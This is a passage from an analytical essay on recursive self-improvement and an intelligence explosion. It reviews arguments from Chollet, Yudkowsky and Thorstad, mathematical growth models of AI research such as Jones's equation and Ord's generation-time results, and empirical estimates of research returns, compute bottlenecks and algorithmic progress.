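In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and where people draw the boundary around the system. Recent models improved greatly at coding and mathematics because developers trained them on tasks with answers that a computer can check. It doesn't follow that they improved at the other things AI research requires. A loop with no new input amplifies its own output, like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and identically trained copies of one model will tend to converge on the same ideas.

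Chalmers's premises need only the kind of recursive self-improvement that *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls "easy", in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems.

Salvaggio's other, more serious point draws on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which treats each improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Timing a program can provide that signal when the goal is faster code, but not when the goal is to choose a research direction. In one experiment Salvaggio describes, AI agents tried to answer questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the research and kept pursuing approaches that were obviously not working.

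This is evidence against a fully automated loop today, but it doesn't show that such a loop is impossible. Every experiment brings in results that no model wrote, so AI research isn't the closed system that the microphone comparison implies. It's still unclear whether AI systems can learn to choose good experiments and abandon bad ones, which researchers can check by repeating the NeurIPS test with each new model.

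### Brains, tools and civilisation

Chollet's other main objection is that a brain is only one part of what makes people capable. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and a brilliant person ten thousand years ago had no writing and few problems to work on. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. On this view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, which no single mind could do, and a superhuman AI would be just one more contributor. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with technology.

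Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI article that these arguments would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. He argues that the differences among humans are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds, so the careers of very clever people don't show how capable a mind can be. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than any human, although people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for many generations.

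The chimpanzee comparison refutes the claim that dependence on an environment rules out large gaps in ability. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, and research has none of these. Chollet's point about culture also has less force now. Developers train language models on much of what civilisation has written, so an AI that does research starts with the culture that Chollet's jungle child lacks.

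Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Better robots build better robots and money makes more money, he said, but obstacles always arise, and progress is linear or levels off. World economic output has grown exponentially, which contradicts this as a general rule. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies, while Chollet blamed the nature of research. Their disagreement is factual, because if Chollet is right, AI researchers will slow down in the same way as human ones.

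### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the claims about growth. Thorstad argues that these claims need extraordinary evidence, because they require very fast growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and gives four reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. A single step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the rest. Energy, money and the size of atoms limit growth. And large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in what computers can do.

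Critics had made related points in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 collection of essays for and against the idea. Its editors defined a singularity hypothesis as a claim that growth in some quantity will accelerate until it causes a break in human history. In the same book, Theodore Modis warned that people who extend accelerating trends tend to forget that such trends flatten out. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

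Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in that collection, set the minimum for one at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. Thorstad's objections are strongest against targets like that, because a small loss in each round of self-improvement compounds over many rounds.

None of the four reasons shows that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do. Physical limits exist, but they may be very far away, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are near them. Yudkowsky guesses in the MIRI article that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, while chips a thousand times faster might speed it up fivefold at most. If those guesses are right, bottlenecks would waste most of the added speed but still leave a very large advantage. Economists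 can try to measure whether a growing AI workforce would make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

The argument from computing power depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already noted that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some other scale. The scale that matters for an explosion is how much research a system can do, which chess ratings and weather forecasts don't measure.

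Thorstad's remaining objection, that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence, depends on how much the hypothesis claims. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to the recent critics. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems could still improve themselves enough in a short time to create new dangers. A tenfold rise in research ability over two years, followed by a plateau, would be consistent with everything in Thorstad's paper.

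Chalmers also doubted that an explosion was inevitable, though for different reasons. He thought that if anything prevented one, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

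## What mathematical growth models say about runaway progress

Bostrom's two equations for a self-improving machine are special cases of a more general one, which most growth models of AI now use in some form:

dA/dt = k × A^p

*A* stands for how efficient or capable AI systems are, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which they improve, and *k* is a constant. The growth exponent, *p*, sets how strongly the current level of *A* affects the rate of improvement. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate, so *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. As *A* rises, its yearly percentage growth shrinks if *p* is below 1 and increases if *p* is above 1.

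The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With *p* at 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before. With *p* at 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With *p* at 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. On a graph, this last curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, which is the singularity in the mathematical sense.

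Every *p* above 1 leads to infinity eventually, but the wait can be long. In this example it is 1/(*p* − 1) years, which is two years if *p* is 1.5, ten if it is 1.1 and a hundred if it is 1.01. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how long the wait might be when *p* is uncertain. In their illustration, software at first improves at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. If *p* is certain to be above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten.

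The curves are also hard to tell apart early on. In the first row of the table, after three months, the slowest and fastest are only about 3% apart. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth if improvements arrive one at a time at random moments. Many small improvements would reveal the acceleration while most of the expected time remained, but large ones would give much less warning. If each improvement doubles *A* and *p* is 1.39, their formula implies that a test with a 5% error rate needs at least six improvements, and by then less than a fifth of the expected time is left. The calculation also assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate exactly, which no one outside an AI company can expect.

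Like Solomonoff, Ord takes the infinity to mean only that the equation breaks down. The equation can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth before that point.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

The power equation gives no reason for *p* to have any particular value. The usual reason comes from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

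dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *L* stays the same and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, so steady exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers. In Jones's account, the additional researchers came from population growth.

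AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research work they get out of each unit of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then computing power times efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce without any new chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β)

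If the number of chips doesn't change, everything in the last bracketed factor is constant and plays the part of *k*. The growth exponent is therefore:

p = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the bigger workforce then more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by 23%. If β is 1.2 instead, *p* is 0.6, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 24%.

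Many authors use a different number, the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. It is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord confusingly writes *r* for what is *p* here.) Li and colleagues give the link between the two:

p − 1 = β × (r − 1)

Since β is positive, *p* and *r* cross 1 at the same point, but they differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.6 and *p* is 1.3. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* at 1.6 but lowers *p* to 1.15. So *r* shows whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. The advantage of *r* is that researchers can estimate it from history, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

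### Fizzle and explosion in a toy model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple example to illustrate this contest between a growing workforce and ideas that get harder to find in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Another doubling allows four, and so on. How soon the next doubling comes depends on how many papers it takes.

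| Papers needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, ... | 2, 3, 4.5 months, ... | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 2, 2 months, ... | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months, ... | 1.71 | 1.42 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the first, the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress fizzles out. In the last, the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, so the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point the growth curve has a vertical asymptote.

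Even if progress eventually fizzles out, it can be fast at first. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI systems first take over all the research. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still doubles five times in the first ten months, a gain of about thirty times. If *r* is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 days and the fifth less than 5 days. Eth and Davidson thought that *r* was more likely than not above 1 in the historical data but might fall below 1 if the supply of chips stopped growing.

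In the long run, *r* has to fall, because software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever. The size of an explosion depends on how far software can improve before that happens. Davidson and Tom Houlden guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance of squeezing in more than ten years of progress.

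### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the power equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power and isn't true in general. At any level of *A*, the time needed for the next small gain is the gain divided by the rate of improvement. Adding up these times over all levels gives the total time to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a vertical asymptote; otherwise, *A* keeps rising but stays finite.

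Ord's main example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*, with a natural logarithm. If *A* starts at 2 and time is in years, *A* reaches about 170 after two years, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. It overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Growth like this could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose as the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil preferred this form to one in which *A* is raised to a power above 1, because a finite world doesn't seem able to hold infinite knowledge.

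Only a narrow range of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time. A little duplicated work or a few harder ideas would push growth out of this range, but the range becomes much wider once a model includes the time it takes to build each new AI system.

### Why generation time matters

All the equations so far assume that each improvement immediately helps find the next one. In practice, a developer first has to write the code, train the model and put it to work, and the generation time includes all these steps.

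If *p* = 2, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, continuous improvement makes *A* infinite after one year. If the same rule instead works once a year, each generation adds *A*² to *A*. *A* is then 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42 and 1,806. It is above three million after five years and about 11 trillion after six. With a fixed generation time, no rule of this kind can make *A* infinite in a finite period, however steep the rule is, because each generation adds a finite amount and only a finite number of generations fit into the period.

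That changes if the generations get shorter. Suppose the first takes a year and, as in Chalmers's example, each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years. Even if each adds just 1 to *A*, *A* passes every finite number before the two years are over. But the tenth generation has to be finished in 17 hours and the twentieth in one minute, including any training, testing and installation.

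Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires both generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up without limit. Even very large gains per generation can't produce one if the generation times shrink too slowly. If those times are one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total has no limit, so there is no asymptote. Growth can still be extremely fast, because more than 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite but about a century, so an asymptote can be a long way off.

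Li and colleagues reach a similar result for Jones's equation. In their version, an improvement immediately makes ideas harder to find but adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of *r*. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.39, the number of digits in *A* eventually doubles about every six months.

These results make it unlikely that growth would reach infinity, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. Generation time matters more in practice at the start. In the yearly example, *A* only doubles in the first year, which leaves people time to notice and respond.

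Eth and Davidson had expected the time needed to train new models to slow an explosion but not prevent it. If a training run initially takes two months and AI systems make training thirty times more efficient, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in about 20 days. Repeating this would keep shortening training runs. Ord agrees that training runs can be shortened this way but expects them to reach a minimum length that further research can't reduce.

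Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the yearly example, *A* doubles almost eleven times in the fifth year, an average of about once every five weeks, although each generation still takes a year. So a company that reports ever-shorter doubling times hasn't shown that its generations are getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

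### Where the growth would stop

The acceleration could end if *A* reaches a ceiling or if a minimum generation time limits how fast *A* can rise.

The ceiling might be far above human ability. Ord lists limits that could set it, including those of reasoning itself, the available energy and matter, silicon chips, and neural networks. But the ceiling might be much lower if AI systems lack data about some fields or become harder to improve as they grow more complex. Jones's equation can't represent a ceiling, because in it ideas can get harder to find but never run out. Its predictions therefore become less trustworthy the further they go beyond present-day AI.

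Ord considers a minimum generation time particularly likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

If each generation improves *A* by 10%, and AI systems cut the generation time from a year to a month, growth rises from 10% a year to more than 200%. Progress accelerates while the generations are getting shorter. Once they stop getting shorter, *A* grows exponentially at the new rate until it approaches a ceiling and levels off. Ord finds this sequence plausible.

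Measurements taken during the acceleration couldn't show whether the curve has an asymptote, because that depends on its whole future. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, *A* would never reach infinity. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous enough without any further acceleration.

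### A model with several feedback loops

In Jones's equation with AI labour, efficiency has to represent everything that makes AI useful in research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, from capability, which is what the trained model can do. They describe each link between quantities by its elasticity, the percentage change in one that results from a 1% change in the other. Three elasticities matter in their basic model:

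- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which is small when ideas get harder to find.
- *b* is the effect of efficiency on capability.
- *c* is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

a + b × c > 1

If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the sum *a* + *bc* is 0.9 when *c* is 1, so progress slows down, and 1.15 when *c* is 1.5, so progress speeds up. In the simple Jones model, *a* is 1 − β and the loop through AI adds λ, so the sum is *p*, and the condition for progress to speed up is again that *p* exceeds 1.

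This version has the advantage of letting the elasticities change. If AI can do only part of the research, or if experiments need more computing power than is available, *c* falls as capability rises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, training might have two stages that each use half the computing power, with AI able to improve only the second. Cutting the second stage's computing power to a hundredth would almost halve the total, and eliminating that stage's use entirely would only halve it. AI would have to start improving the first stage for the acceleration to continue.

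AI systems might also improve mainly at the narrow abilities needed for algorithm research. The self-improvement loop could then accelerate while progress on broader, economically useful abilities did not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because computers can check results in programming and mathematics.

Revenue adds further loops because it pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops and the software loop can sustain acceleration if they are strong enough together, even when the software loop could not do so alone. Most software models assume a fixed supply of chips, so they may make acceleration look harder than it is.

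They also roughly estimated whether the software loop is strong enough today. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Efficiency and research effort seem to have grown at about the same rate, which puts the return to research at about 1. On their scale, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. The loop is therefore strong enough if one more point on the index raises effective research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

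The best available figure, 9% per point, was below that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the uplift from AI was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining.

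The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A lower figure would strengthen the conclusion for the period as a whole. But recent gains could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. If the first eight points added 2% each, the last eight must have added almost 17% each to reach the fourfold figure. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in the model.

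### More AI researchers or better ones

None of these models explains how much more research a more intelligent AI can do. Ord points out that the standard derivation, with labour equal to computing power times efficiency, describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the same chips run more and more AI researchers of unchanged ability. Ord regards this as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

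Eth and Davidson count gains in ability as gains in efficiency. If a new AI system produces as much useful thinking as two copies of the old one, they count the software as having doubled. This works as an accounting method, but it assumes that enough copies of a weaker system can replace a stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

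Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without growing the AI workforce. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. Some human work can always remain, as long as its share shrinks quickly enough. When Tadepalli ran simulations with estimates from recent AI progress, both improved fast enough in 49% of them, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two.

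This is an improvement, but the same problem remains within each task. An AI that does a task brilliantly still counts the same as one that does it adequately and cheaply. That may be reasonable for fixing bugs, but it poorly describes choosing a research direction, where one very good idea can be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by treating the effect of capability as an unknown to be measured. They say this effect depends on the "returns to intelligence", which researchers understand poorly, so the proportionality thesis that Chalmers considered crucial remains open.

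The models also assume that AI systems put their effort into improving AI, though a developer could decide otherwise. Li and colleagues show that diverting a fixed share of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, only delays an asymptote, while diverting a growing share can remove it. With *r* at 1.39, growth becomes merely exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% when *A* is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level. This result doesn't show whether the safety research would keep up.

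Even if one measure of AI ability goes to infinity, other abilities might lag behind. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. That time goes to infinity if the system becomes perfectly reliable, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves in much the same way. Ord also doubts that today's training methods, even with unlimited computing power, would produce systems that excel at tasks whose results nobody can reliably score.

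## What past research data say about diminishing returns and computing power

Estimating *r*, the returns to research effort, requires measuring how fast algorithms improved and how fast research effort grew. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort doubled each year, *r* would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Nobody has a good record of research effort or software progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. They compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, as given by Chan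 and colleagues, runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The other two intervals include values on both sides of the threshold. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from progress that soon fades to very rapid acceleration.

Paper counts miss ideas that come from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers, which were inspired largely by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for each field's output, so they had to assume that software progress was steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If software efficiency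 accelerated too, dividing one average growth rate by the other underestimates *r*.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts *r* slightly below 1.

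In a software-driven explosion, though, only labour grows. If labour has a third of the weight and the chips stay fixed, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates must be divided by three. Even the highest, 1.9, becomes 0.6, which is too low for the feedback to sustain itself. Whether that correction is right depends on how well extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power.

### Why harder ideas don't settle the question

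In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research in fields as different as computer chips, farming and drug development. This finding is compatible with an *r* above 1.

Chips are the clearest case. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research effort, which is about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so *r* was close to 5, even though each doubling took more work than the one before. Chip progress didn't run away because better chips did not automatically produce more chip engineers. The history does show that a research staff of fixed size could not have kept up the pace.

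Bloom and co-authors measured effort in spending, which includes equipment, so comparing it with AI labour needs some care. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower if only the labour grows.

### Tenfold in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. λ, the effect of more researchers on the pace of progress, averages 1.40 across the three fields, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, averages 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 31% (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

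A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, then nine take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At the end, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- AI systems do all the research, and λ and β keep their historical values throughout.
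- Neither computing power nor data holds the work back.
- Better software enlarges the research workforce in proportion, either by running more AI researchers on the same chips or by making each one more capable.
- Each improvement goes to work immediately, without a wait for training.

The assumption about computing power is the weakest. Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed supply of chips lowers λ to 0.47, so each doubling takes 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less time.

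The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, although duplicated work should keep the increase below a factor of two. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data can't determine λ and β separately and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable. But the seventeen-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, *r* would be the same and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

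The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, although replacing a few thousand people with the equivalent of millions of top researchers would presumably raise the pace at once. Estimates of *r* also mostly leave out progress in post-training, so the true value could be higher.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A good researcher can save computing power by choosing experiments carefully or testing an idea on a small model first, but somebody eventually has to run the experiment. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which laboratories increase their computing power per researcher when researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. Ho and Whitfill's division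 by three assumes that σ is exactly 1.

When labour and computing power are complements, adding labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. In Tom Davidson's example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The limit depends heavily on the weight of computing power in research today. The same formula gives a maximum speed-up of 32 times if computing power has half the weight, less than 8 times if it has two-thirds, and about 1,000 times if it has a quarter. Even a few months of thirtyfold speed-up would produce years' worth of progress, so a limit doesn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion.

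Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will buy more of whichever input gets relatively cheaper, and that the size of this shift shows how easily one input can replace the other.

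In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The second model measures computing power by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

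The answer reverses because the two models imply opposite price changes. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computation, as they would if it could replace labour. The other model uses the price of an experiment at the size of the largest training runs, which rose because those runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If the price of computation halves and the largest run grows tenfold, such an experiment costs five times as much. By that measure, laboratories spent a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it with labour.

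For the pessimistic case, Whitfill and Wu show that software progress could explode on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, the opposite of what Bloom and co-authors found elsewhere. One objection is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In the second model this doesn't help, because developers use the same gains to make their largest training runs more ambitious, and realistic tests have to grow with them. A developer that stopped raising its ambitions could run more tests of the old size, but that returns to the original question of whether such tests would still teach it enough.

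The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model therefore assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure. The baseline result also changed when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, with σ falling from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

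### Where algorithmic progress came from

Growing computing budgets may also have made past software progress look greater than it was. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 models and estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct that gain piece by piece. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying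 the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they didn't test, the total was below 100 times.

The researchers found much of the missing progress when they made the models larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Counted in doublings, 88% of that total comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance, and the benefit of both depends on scale. The 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable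 numbers inside a network.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains, but noted that this could be too low if the design made it easier to use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues show that a yearly growth rate can be misleading in that case. They consider a series of transformers that all have the same improvement, which halves the computation needed, and that are each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers.

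The choice of growth rate can decide whether *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume research effort is tripling every year. They also cite a much higher estimate of software progress from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which covers all of AI development, not only the main training run.

| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
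| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | about 1.35 times | 0.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing training runs | 2.1 times | 0.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 times | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, all of AI development | 10 times | 2.1 |

These figures cover different years, so the last column only shows how sensitive *r* is. None of them has been corrected for fixed chips.

If most progress depends on scale, a shortage of chips would slow progress in algorithms as well as training runs. It could also hide good ideas, because an improvement that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues, who knew what they were looking for, detected the transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, which suggests that a careful series of small tests can sometimes reveal such improvements.

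Another explanation for the pattern, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. This can't be tested with past data from frontier developers, because their budgets kept growing.

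### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI is already making research more productive, discoveries might be arriving faster. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked every public data series they could find for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI.

Reports of security flaws accelerated most sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. The count for the browser Firefox rose from 210 to 342. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, though attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

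Mathematics probably accelerated too. New preprints in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, though the number of problems solved is a poor measure of their importance.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series that track improvements in algorithms, which are the closest public evidence on the software loop. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. An AI system set the latest recognised record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

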